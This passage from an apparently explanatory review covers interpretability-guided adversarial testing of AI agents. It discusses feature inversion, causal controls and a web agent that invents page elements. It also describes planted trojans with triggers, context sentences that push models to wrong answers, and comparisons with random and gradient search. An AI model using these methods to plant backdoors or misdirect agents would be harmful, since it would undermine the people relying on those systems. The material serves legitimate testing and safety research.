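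Two inputs can lead to nearly the same output through different internal states. An agent's failure on a garbled prompt may therefore depend on a state that ordinary text never produces. The evidence is mixed. Melamed and colleagues expected that ablating the most distinctive activations would disrupt garbled prompts more than natural ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same. They also used GCG without a fluency penalty, so their results may not apply to the more readable text from EPO-Assist. To check, a tester could train the same kind of probe and discard test inputs that it can easily tell from real ones.

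### Training a model to write the text

A more recent method avoids a new search for each feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that activates it. They call the result a MAEM, for "maximally-activating example metamodel". It first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for text $x$ with a high score

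$$s(v, x) = \max_{t}\, \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $v$ is the chosen direction and $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activations at token $t$. The score is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. Anyone can check a text by running the original model on it, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

In one experiment, the targets were activations from passages that the MAEM had never seen. For 64 of these targets, the best of eight MAEM texts had an average similarity to the target of 0.81, compared with 0.40 for EPO and 0.39 for GCG. Searching 10 million tokens of ordinary text gave about 0.56. The searches also took far longer. EPO used 280 times as much computing time per target as the MAEM needed to write 64 texts, excluding the MAEM's training.

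EPO's poor result is compatible with ContextBench, where it easily beat the corpus examples, because the two studies measure different things. Pushing one feature far above its normal level, as in ContextBench, is easier than reproducing the whole state that a natural passage produces in the model.

The MAEM's texts were also natural. A separate language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages the targets came from. The MAEM therefore largely removes the trade-off between activation and fluency, at least for short texts and this one model.

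For 89 per cent of SAE features, at least one of eight texts activated the feature above the SAE's threshold. For 31 per cent of features, the best text activated the feature more strongly than any example in the corpus. But 6.5 per cent of features didn't fire in any of 64 attempts. Failures were more common for rare features and for those that depend on position. The MAEM missed 29 per cent of features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1 per cent of those about a topic. The misses on lists and tables matter for agents because web pages and tool outputs contain many of both.

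De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained small trojans into the model, each with a single direction that detects its trigger. Given that direction, the MAEM named the trigger in 69 per cent of its texts when the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, but in none when it was a three-digit code. The MAEM's texts for one feature also tend to resemble each other, so a tester who relied on them might miss some of what activates the feature.

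### From a passage to an environment

These methods all produce short passages, but an agent may read thousands of tokens and take dozens of actions. A feature that responds to a sentence on its own may respond less when the sentence is part of a long task. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a related effect in Tülu 3, an open language model that rejects some true claims about inventions when they are phrased in a style from its training data. Adding earlier exchanges before the claim reduced these rejections but didn't eliminate them. The rejections became less common even when the model had rejected other true claims in those exchanges.

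The feature's meaning can also change during the task. According to *PAIR* (2026), once an agent's earlier steps contain errors, probes for correct steps begin to track whether a new step agrees with the earlier ones. A tester who chose such a direction at the first step would then be testing for that agreement instead of correctness. Small changes in formatting can also weaken a direction's effect. In the web agent from *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, a probe's direction for invented page elements lost much of its steering effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

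The tester also controls only part of what the agent reads. The agent's own messages and actions fill much of the context, and they determine which page or tool output comes next. A passage on the third page has no effect if the agent never opens that page.

Several research groups have built realistic tests for agents without using features. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a program that starts from ordinary computer tasks, proposes plausible harms, and slightly rewrites the harmless instructions to make those harms more likely. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates whole scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour. *ProbeAgent* comes closest to the missing step. It turns the explanation of a failed run into a new environment, checks that the environment is valid, and runs the same agent in it to see whether the error recurs. In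 one such error, the agent calculates a total but stops before saving the report.

*JevOut* (2026) suggests that a tester may not need features to find natural text that changes a model's decision. Its experiments add context to questions a model has answered correctly, including some about which tool to call. A single sentence written to push the model towards a particular wrong answer succeeded on 16.9 per cent of questions for one model and 16.2 per cent for another. With up to 64 attempts per question, guided only by the models' outputs, the rates rose to 61.4 and 72.6 per cent.

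No published work from 2026 appears to build a multi-step environment around a chosen feature, although the tools to do so now exist. A MAEM could write the passages, and a language model could work them into product pages or email threads. The tester would then measure the feature when the agent makes its choice and drop any environment in which the feature no longer fires. The share of environments kept would show how much of the success with short passages carries over to agents.

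## Whether the detector that was read is what makes the agent fail

The chosen feature may fire at every step in an environment where the agent fails and still have nothing to do with the failure. In the invented coin game, the painted curve raised the number of missed coins from 3 in 200 levels to 61, but it may or may not have done so through the coin channel. A tester needs to know whether it did to predict what else will fool the agent or to choose a repair.

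### Three ways to misread a feature

The feature may predict the failure without causing it. Suppose a channel fires whenever the agent runs at full speed. Agents hit more saws at full speed, so the channel will predict collisions well, but a painted shape that activates it won't cause collisions. Probes are especially prone to this problem. In Sokoban, probes could read out future box movements, but edits to the path channels gave much better evidence that the network acts on its plan.

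The network may also have a second detector for the same thing, as the CoinRun agent did for buzzsaws. If the curve fools both detectors, the test may work because the agent is acting on the one the tester hasn't found, and the tester may wrongly blame the one they read.

Finally, the label may describe what activates the feature and still be wrong about what the feature does. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. Suppose that in the training text all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to write the masculine "el" might then detect either doctors or men, and the examples that activate it most strongly would look the same in both cases. If it detects doctors, the model is guessing gender from profession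 and should make a mistake on a sentence about a female doctor, but if it detects men, the model should translate that sentence correctly. A tester who picks the wrong label will therefore wrongly predict whether the model fails on that sentence.

### Three controls

Each of these errors has a control that can expose it, and the coin game shows how they work.

**Keep the cue and stop the feature from firing.** The coin channel has a separate activation for each part of the picture, so the tester can set it to zero around the painted curve and leave the real coin alone. If $F$ is the number of levels in which the agent misses the coin, the share of the curve's effect that runs through the channel is roughly

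$$\frac{F_{\text{curve}} - F_{\text{curve, channel off}}}{F_{\text{curve}} - F_{\text{no curve}}}$$

If the agent now misses the coin in 25 levels, the channel's share of the effect is $(61-25)/(61-3)$, or 62 per cent, and the rest arises some other way. If the agent still misses it in about 61, either the channel didn't contribute to the failure or another detector fully compensates for it.

One test is to replace the curve at the fork with something that fires the same channel but looks different, such as a brass lamp. If the agent heads for the lamp too, the channel probably causes the failure. If it ignores the lamp, the curve may work through something the two shapes don't share.

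Researchers can also test an equally large change that does not activate the coin channel. A blue curve of the same size in the same place might leave the channel inactive. If the agent still misses the coin just as often, any distraction at the fork can cause the failure, and the coin channel does not explain it. When researchers edit activations directly, the equivalent control is to add a vector of the same length in a random direction. The extra sentence about John in the GPT-2 experiment on names was a control of this kind.

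The original reading of the detector needs a check too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon in an MRI scanner appeared to respond to the emotions of people in photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues point out that attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A tester can therefore run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the agent's network. If it also finds a "coin detector" there, the tester should be suspicious of the first one.

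To include the levels with the curve painted out and three further controls, the tester must run 1,000 levels instead of 200. This is trivial in a simple game but slow and expensive on live websites.

### A web agent that invents buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* is the most detailed causal study of a failure in a language-model agent. It examines why a web agent tries to use page elements that don't exist. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. At each step it gets the task, a simplified version of a live web page, and a list of available actions, with firm instructions to choose from the list. In one case, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop".

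The agent took 2,071 actions over 300 tasks, and 32.6 per cent of them named an element that was not on the list. Most of the invented elements were sensible guesses such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The researchers translated the activations at each layer into the words they most favoured. When the agent invented an element, words like these ranked highest from about layer 21 of the 28, often after the Chinese word for "search" had appeared in earlier layers. The agent seems to choose an element it expects a website to have without checking whether it is there.

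The researchers trained probes to tell invented actions from valid ones at several points in the text, including the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. They measured each probe by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen invented action than to a randomly chosen valid one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{invented}}) > s(x_{\text{valid}})\big)$$

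At the end of the prompt, the best probe scored 0.80 on 356 actions from tasks it hadn't trained on, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Something in the activations therefore distinguishes the two cases before the agent starts to write.

To test whether this signal affects the agent's actions, they steered the agent along the probes' directions, towards the valid side. The table compares steering at the end of the prompt with steering slightly later, at the start of the part of the action that names the element. "Fixed" is the share of invented actions that became valid, and "broken" is the share of valid actions that became invented.

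| Steering strength | End of prompt: fixed | End of prompt: broken | Start of element: fixed | Start of element: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 0.8% | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 36.6% | 1.5% | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 29.3% | 29.5% | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Steering with the later direction gave the best result, 85 per cent fixed and 7 per cent broken, which is good evidence that this direction affects the agent's choice. Steering with the earlier probe, which predicted the failure before the agent began to write, fixed at most 41.5 per cent, so that probe is more useful for predicting failures than for correcting them.

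The percentages also fit a sample of only about 41 invented actions and 130 valid ones, in which case the 85 per cent would be 35 actions. If the same rates held for everything the agent did, steering would cut the share of invented actions from 32.6 to about 9.5 per cent, and half of the remaining ones would be new mistakes caused by steering. A "fixed" action is only one that was on the list, and it might not be a useful step. The study doesn't report steering in a random direction of the same length, though that seems unlikely to fix so many errors while breaking so few valid actions.

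The direction also depends on the prompt's layout. When a numbered list of actions replaced the original JSON, the same steering fixed 58.1 per cent instead of 85.4 per cent. A tester who had labelled the direction "about to invent an element" would have been right for only one prompt format.

They also tried to find the parts of the network responsible by adding noise to single attention heads and amplifying single multilayer perceptrons tenfold. Most of these edits did little. Some made the agent name elements that didn't exist, but the names were mostly garbled strings of code, nothing like "Search make, model, or keyword". More generally, making an agent fail by ablating parts of it doesn't explain how it fails when undamaged.

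Editing several parts at once worked little better. The best combination, tripling the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halving that of three perceptrons, fixed 8.9 per cent of invented actions but broke 2.4 per cent of valid ones. Editing the ten heads that had looked most important individually fixed 4.4 per cent and broke 3.5 per cent. No small set of parts seems to control this failure, so if removing one suspected feature changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the feature was not involved.

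### Removing the action the agent wanted

One experiment in the study changed the agent's input instead of its network. The researchers took steps at which the agent had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list, and ran the agent again. The deletion caused the failure in 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, the agent chose something else on the list. If the agent invented an element whenever the one it wanted was missing, the deletion should have caused the failure nearly every time.

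This is the most important result for feature-guided tests. Steering the network's internal features repaired most of the failures, but the obvious change to the environment caused them in only 38 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things, and 38 per cent is a substantial effect on steps that had all gone well before. Still, someone who had seen only the steering result would probably have expected to produce the failure at will.

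The deletion test also lacks the third control. The researchers don't report deleting some other action from the same list, so part of the 38 per cent may come from disturbing the page at all. They also didn't use the probe to choose what to delete, because they wanted matched pairs of runs to analyse rather than a test of the agent. The study already had everything needed for a feature-guided version, which would try each possible deletion, find the one that raises the probe's score most, and check whether it causes more inventions than a random deletion does.

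### Why long runs defeat the usual methods

Researchers often use activation patching to trace a cause inside a network. They run the network on two nearly identical inputs, copy activations from one run into the other, and see which copies move the second run's output toward the first's. The method suits single sentences, where researchers can change one name and keep everything else the same. For example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location changes the answer from Paris to Rome, and researchers know which words' activations to trace.

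An agent's original and altered runs stop being comparable after one action. In the deletion experiment, the two runs chose the same action at the next step only 28 per cent of the time, and by then the pages they were on shared 52 per cent of their combined vocabulary. Copying activations between these runs would mix the effect of the deletion with the effect of a different page. The deletion also had no steady effect on the rate of invented actions, which was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the original runs at the next step, 6.7 lower at the step after, and 12.1 higher at the one after that.

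The input that matters also varies from step to step. When the agent wrote "Search", adding noise to the list of actions cut the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. So the list affects the choice even when the agent names something that isn't on it. We can't tell from this which property of the list is responsible, and there is no simple swap to try, as there is for the Eiffel Tower. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier. Scrambling the list made no difference in those steps, because the agent could also get the name from the record of its previous steps, which is part of the text and grows as the agent works.

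An agent may also commit to a plan over several steps. The probe detected signs of the failure before the agent began to write, and some of these signs may have come from earlier pages. A researcher who examines only the step where the agent fails could therefore miss the cause.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by comparing failure rates over many runs, as in the coin game, instead of matching activations between two runs. It also helps to test in a simulator, which, unlike a live website, can return to an exact earlier state.

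### Signs of failure in a robot

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown used a simulator in this way to study OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns a camera picture and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They ran it 500 times on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots (stovetop coffee makers) on a stove. It succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the runs. The rest failed because they reached the 520-step limit.

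The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the model's activations, then trained a simple classifier to predict success or failure from the features' average strength over the latest 40 steps. The classifier had an AUC of 0.81 over all frames from held-out runs, and the raw activations did about as well. Predicting failure is less impressive if the robot has already dropped something out of reach, so the researchers restored saved states from each run and let the model continue from them several times. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most about one in ten continuations would succeed.

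Before that point, the SAE features still separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the raw activations, though the margins of error overlap. A sensitive alarm caught 88 per cent of failures in time but also went off in 64 per cent of successful runs. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14 per cent but caught only a third of failures in time.

Some individual features were closely tied to whether a run succeeded. Of the 30 runs that most strongly activated feature 480, 29 failed. For feature 1578, 28 of the top 30 succeeded. In the recordings, feature 480 fires strongly while the robot stands almost still near the object it should pick up, so the feature may reflect that the robot is already stuck rather than cause the failure.

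The researchers therefore looked at the moments when the feature's activation was rising. In the moka pot task, the robot had reached the middle pot and stayed in contact with it without moving it to the stove. They used a vision-language model to describe such moments, then checked whether the descriptions could identify new clips in which the feature was active. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.76 across 12 feature-task pairs, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled between features. In one pair, the description scored lower than its shuffled counterpart.

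Some of these results may also have arisen because the features detected hard tasks. The robot completed the task with two moka pots only 12 per cent of the time, so a feature that just detected those pots would precede failure in about 88 per cent of runs. This is less likely for feature 480, whose top runs came from four different tasks. But the classifier already did better than chance in the first 80 steps, with an AUC of 0.68, and it may partly have been detecting the hard tasks. The study's baseline for accuracy, which always predicts the more common result, can't rule this out.

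The point of no return shows that the signal often appears while the robot can still recover, which a correlation with the final result wouldn't establish. But it doesn't show that any feature causes the failure. Rogers and colleagues report no ablation or steering, and they call their descriptions "candidate causal explanations". An earlier robot study they cite, by Swann and colleagues, did intervene and found that some SAE features can steer a robot's movements.

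The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in the simulator. A tester could restore the state just before feature 480 rises and continue the run many times, ablating the feature in half of them. If the robot finished the task more often with the feature ablated, and ablating a random feature of similar strength didn't help, feature 480 would be part of the cause of the failure. If ablating it made no difference, the feature would still be useful as a warning of failure, but it would be a poor basis for designing a new obstacle.

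### What fires a feature and what it does

A label that describes only the input can be accurate and still lead to a bad test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often this might happen using DAFI, a program that writes separate descriptions of what fires an SAE feature and what the feature does. To check the first description, DAFI writes text that should fire the feature and closely related text that shouldn't. To check the second, it strengthens the feature and records which words the model becomes more or less likely to write next.

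They applied it to 250 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, and 215 of them had reliable descriptions at both ends. For 29.3 per cent of these, the two descriptions meant the same thing. For 63.7 per cent they differed but were recognisably connected, and for the remaining 7 per cent the researchers found no established connection.

| What fires the feature | What the feature makes more likely | Connection |
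|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same meaning |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Related |
| Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" | Related |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" | Related |
| "Progress" and similar words | "whilst", "enquiry" | None established |

The combined figure of 70.7 per cent makes the problem sound worse than it is. A tester who knows that a feature fires on trucks will still make roughly correct predictions if the feature pushes the model towards words about freight. The feature for "alone" is a more serious case. A tester who had seen only what fires it might predict a sympathetic answer to a lonely customer, when the feature pushes the model towards disgust. Nobody would predict that the feature for "progress" promotes British spellings. The researchers used their own judgement, with help from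 a language model, to separate "same" from "related". They measured effects on the next word the model writes, so the gap could be larger or smaller for an agent's choice of action.

Sometimes the label is wrong even about what makes the feature fire, and the tester must decide whether to rewrite the label or give up on the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for this problem. They note that language models now usually both write and grade the labels, with no correct answer to compare against. Their tool shows a person how far three independent labels and three grading methods agree. This helps the person separate features that fire on unrelated things from features with a clear pattern that the labels missed, such as a shared word ending. Only the second kind is worth relabelling for a test.

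### Features that vanish when the wording changes

A feature may also stop firing when the tester paraphrases a passage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase, using SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features for each word. In their largest SAE for GPT-2, common features stayed active 95.6 per cent of the time, and rare ones only 58.5 per cent.

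Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 made the SAE's copy of the activations more accurate but reduced the figure for rare features from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. At the larger $k$, many more features have scores close to the cutoff, so a slight change in wording can push one below it. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised the figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

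This complicates the first control. If the tester rewords a passage and the feature stops firing but the agent still fails, that doesn't show the feature was irrelevant. The underlying activations may hardly have changed, and the SAE may have dropped the feature at the cutoff. It is safer to also measure the feature's score before the cutoff and to remove its direction from the activations directly. The features a tester cares about are likely to be rare, since a feature for a specific odd situation won't fire often in ordinary text.

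Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the problem more formally. They call SAEs and similar tools replacement networks, because researchers read features from them in place of the model's own computation. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a germ culture concern pathogens, but after a slight rewording they concern workplace culture. Someone who relied on these features to block dangerous requests would let the reworded sentence through.

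They tested five families of models. Replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features in place, depending on the model, and having a language model rewrite the sentence left roughly 5 to 14. Trying out paraphrases can't rule out a worse one, however, so they also looked for guarantees. For an SAE, they define the gap as the smallest $\delta$ for which

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

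where $\mathcal{H}$ is a region that contains the activations from all the paraphrases they consider. The left-hand side is the largest error in any single number of the SAE's copy. A program then proves an upper limit on $\delta$ for the whole region. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Training an SAE with this limit in mind reduced it by about 90 per cent.

Even then, they could guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would survive every change in the region. This is a worst-case figure, and the region includes mixtures of activations that real sentences may never produce. Some of the instability also comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. When the model's behaviour changes, its features ought to change too, so these results don't prove that the features are mostly artefacts. They do suggest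 that a tester should check a feature on several wordings before building anything around it.

### The case for reading neurons directly

One answer to these problems is to read the model's own neurons instead of a replacement network. A neuron is part of the model, so it can't be an unfaithful copy of it, and no second network adds a cutoff. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls this a working hypothesis and says that the exact share depends on how many weak activations one counts.

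Weak activations matter more to a tester than to most researchers. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as natural extensions of a single idea, which seems a fair description of the neuron. But adversarial tests often depend on loose connections like these, such as the coin channel's response to a yellow curve. A label that correctly describes 90 per cent of what a neuron does can therefore omit the part that would make the agent fail.

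*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to this work, notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems in situations nobody had seen, and it stresses the distribution of prompts. This is a fair concern for testers, because a neuron's description usually comes from ordinary text, and an adversarial environment may be nothing like that text.

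Shone and Dunlap offer a better way to label neurons, based on what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. It seems to do two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output both times. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move the neuron to most other layers.

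This mostly agrees with DAFI. Both studies found that descriptions of the input leave out much of what a feature does. Shone and Dunlap are more optimistic because the output usually has one clear meaning when someone examines it. In a companion piece, they report that neurons chosen by input and output together helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Finding such behaviours is closer to a tester's job than scoring labels is, and this result is the best practical evidence so far that a careful reading can lead to a hidden fault.

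Clear labels still leave the problem of the second detector. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them have a readable connection to the fact. A test that makes one well-understood neuron misfire may therefore leave the agent's action unchanged. The tester would do better to collect the neurons that push towards the same wrong action, find a cue that activates most of them, and apply the three controls to the whole group.

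## How feature-guided tests compare with random and gradient-based search

A tester may spend days collecting a group of neurons, finding a cue that activates most of them and running three controls before seeing a single failure. Running the agent on random levels could reveal several failures in that time. Whether studying the agent's internal features is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes and how many more failures it uncovers, and few studies have measured both.

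### What a fair comparison needs

In the invented coin game, the agent misses the coin in 61 of 200 levels with a painted curve. If it misses the coin in only one of 200 ordinary levels, the 61-fold difference would still not show how much the coin detector improved testing. Levels with forks are harder than ordinary levels even without the curve, and ordinary levels contain no painted shapes at all. The random levels also took minutes to run, while inspecting the agent's features took days.

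Both methods should therefore get the same budget, which should include all resources used before the first test. *ProbeAgent* similarly aims to find as many distinct, well-supported kinds of failure as possible within a fixed budget for building, validating and running the tests. For a feature-guided method, the budget would also have to cover reading the network's internals.

Both methods should also draw from the same pool of possible tests. If the guided levels can contain painted shapes, the random levels should contain them too, in random places. Otherwise we would credit the detector with the idea of painting the background, which someone might have had without it.

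A second kind of random control keeps the whole procedure but replaces the chosen feature with a random one. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP by using 100 random neurons. Without this control, researchers may credit the feature with an improvement that another part of the method caused. In Jao and Lampinen's audits, for example, the random control showed that most of the improvement came from following several conversations at once.

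The number of failures a method finds can differ from the number of distinct causes. The 61 missed coins all have one cause, while 61 failures from random search might have a dozen. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a review of experiments in ordinary software testing, found that many papers counted "unique crashes" by rules of thumb that greatly overstate the number of bugs and sometimes count different bugs as one. It recommends counting distinct bugs, running the baseline under the same conditions, and repeating each experiment often enough for a statistical test. ProbeAgent groups failures by cause and accepts a description only if it covers every failure in the group and excludes the most similar ones outside it.

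The failures should also be ones that could occur in use. ProbeAgent admits a test only if a reference solution passes it and doing nothing fails it. A separate reviewer then checks the test for shortcuts and missing requirements. ProbeAgent attributes an error to the agent rather than to one awkward task only if it tries at least three new tasks with the same suspected trigger and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them.

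*DeepGD* (2023) comes close to meeting several of these conditions, although it tests neural networks in general and not agents. It compares ways of selecting a fixed number of tests by counting the distinct faults each selection reveals. Its own method, which doesn't use the tested network's internal activations, found on average 15 percentage points more of the faults than the best white-box method and 41 points more than the worst. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* had already found that choosing varied images revealed more faults than neuron coverage did, and took less time. In both studies, the methods that did worse reward new or unusual activations, and neither study tried choosing tests based on a feature whose meaning was understood.

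### When reading the network pays for itself

Let one trial cost $c$, in seconds or in money, and let each random trial make the agent fail with probability $p$, independently of the others. The first failure takes $1/p$ trials on average and costs $c/p$. Guided trials make the agent fail with probability $q$, but the tester first has to pay $R$ to read the network, so the first failure costs $R + c/q$. Reading pays for itself when

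$$R + \frac{c}{q} < \frac{c}{p}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R < c\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{q}\right)$$

The CoinRun agent lost about one level in 200, so $p = 0.005$. If it loses one guided level in ten and we measure effort in trials ($c = 1$), reading the features is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than $200 - 10 = 190$ trials.

| Random failure rate, p | Guided failure rate, q | Reading must cost less than |
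|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 190 trials |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 trials |
| 0.005 | 0.006 | 33 trials |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 trials |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 999,990 trials |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 500,000 trials |

If the hypothesis is wrong, $q$ is close to $p$ and guidance saves almost no trials. If the guided levels are easier than ordinary ones, the right-hand side is negative, and the tester would have done better not to read the features, even if reading them took no effort. But when failures are as rare as one in a million, a hypothesis that only doubles the failure rate saves half a million trials on average.

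The time each trial takes matters as much as how rare the failure is. A computer that can play a million levels overnight needs about one night to find a one-in-a-million failure, six days less than a researcher who spends a week reading channels. A web agent that takes two minutes per run would need nearly four years for the same million runs on one machine, so a week of reading would be much faster. If the web agent fails once in 200 runs, however, the 190 trials take a little over six hours.

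The tester doesn't know $q$ in advance. Suppose one hypothesis in five is right and gives $q = 0.1$, while the other four lead to levels that the agent always passes. A sensible tester goes back to random levels after 29 guided levels without a failure, because a correct hypothesis would have produced one by then with 95 per cent probability. On average, reading the agent's features then saves only about 13 trials for the CoinRun agent, but about 190,000 for an agent that fails one time in a million.

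The formula covers a single failure. Once someone has worked out what the coin channel does, they may be able to produce hundreds more missed coins with little extra work, but these all count as the same failure, and finding a new kind may require a new interpretation. Random search needs a full search for each failure, though it sometimes finds a new kind without any further analysis.

To compare guided tests with gradient-based search, the tester replaces $c/p$ with the average computation that gradient-based search needs to find a failure. Reading the model's internal features may also reduce the computation that gradient-based search needs. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that its method needs much less computation than a search that uses gradients alone.

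### Starting with random tests

Software testers have studied the same trade-off for decades. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, divide a program's possible inputs into groups, so that within each group either every input reveals the same error or none does. They imagine an ideal systematic method that tests every group exactly once. Random testing wastes effort by returning to groups it has already tried, but it spends no time on analysis. If the tester wants the groups tried so far to contain a share $x$ of all inputs, random testing gets there first on average whenever the systematic method takes more than

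$$\frac{1}{e\,x - e\,x^2}$$

times as long per test, where $e \approx 2.718$. For $x = 0.9$ the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. Here the tester pays for analysis at every test instead of once at the start, which is closer to a search that reads activations as it goes.

In this model, random testing finds errors quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once that method is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, this mixture roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. For an agent, that would mean running random levels first and switching to feature-guided tests when new kinds of failure stop turning up.

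Recent experiments on agents also show how much testing time extra analysis can take up. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several testing programs that were given the same amount of time. On BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, random testing ran about 445,000 tests and found 8,026 crashes. MDPFuzz found 11,945, or 49 per cent more. Random testing came second, ahead of more elaborate programs, one of which found less than a hundredth as many crashes as MDPFuzz. Some of these programs train an additional network or build a model of the likely inputs, which leaves less time for running tests.

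About one random test in 55 made this robot crash, so even a perfect hypothesis ($q = 1$) would have saved only about 54 trials. This robot, like any agent that fails often, is therefore a poor subject for showing what interpretability can add.

Results in this area also need to be replicated. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) claims to be the first known replication study in reinforcement-learning policy testing.

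### Twelve planted trojans

All such comparisons are difficult partly because nobody knows how many failures there are to find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by training 12 known failures, called trojans, into the image classifier ResNet-50. They then measured whether interpretability tools could help people discover the triggers.

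The trojans were of three types, with four of each:

- **Patches.** A small picture pasted anywhere in the image changes the label. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time.
- **Styles.** The whole image takes on a texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. Elephant skin produced "ice cream" every time.
- **Natural features.** An ordinary object appears in the photograph. A fork produced "cicada" in 30.8 per cent of cases, and the other three objects worked 37 to 43 per cent of the time.

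Half of the patches and styles worked only on pictures of one class. A strawberry patch, for example, worked only on pictures of red wolves. To plant a patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For a natural feature, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering the images themselves. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

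They first tried 16 attribution tools. The task was meant to be easy, because the images already contained a trigger patch and the tools only had to highlight it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

The main experiment used nine methods that generate or find pictures of possible triggers without access to any example of them. Seven came from earlier work, and the other two were SNAFUE and a version of the generated-patch method that trains the whole image generator instead of adjusting one patch. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They showed these ten to people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each method, and another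 hundred saw the pictures from all nine together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

Participants averaged no more than 50 per cent correct with any single method, while guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. SNAFUE and the two kinds of generated patch did best. Showing participants the pictures from all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some methods showed no convincing sign of success, and none worked in general for styles. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which was less accurate and less consistent.

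### Inner neurons and the output neuron

Two of the benchmark's methods come closest to reading detectors. For each trojan, both used ten neurons in the last layer before the output and generated a picture that strongly activated each one. These pictures helped people less than pictures generated for the output neuron itself, which was the "cicada" neuron for the fork trojan.

Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, a network usually recognises something like a fork through a pattern across many neurons, so a visualisation of any single neuron doesn't show it. Second, the neurons that contribute most to "cicada" mostly detect the ordinary features of cicadas, which distract from the trigger. The output neuron at least combines everything that leads to the wrong answer.

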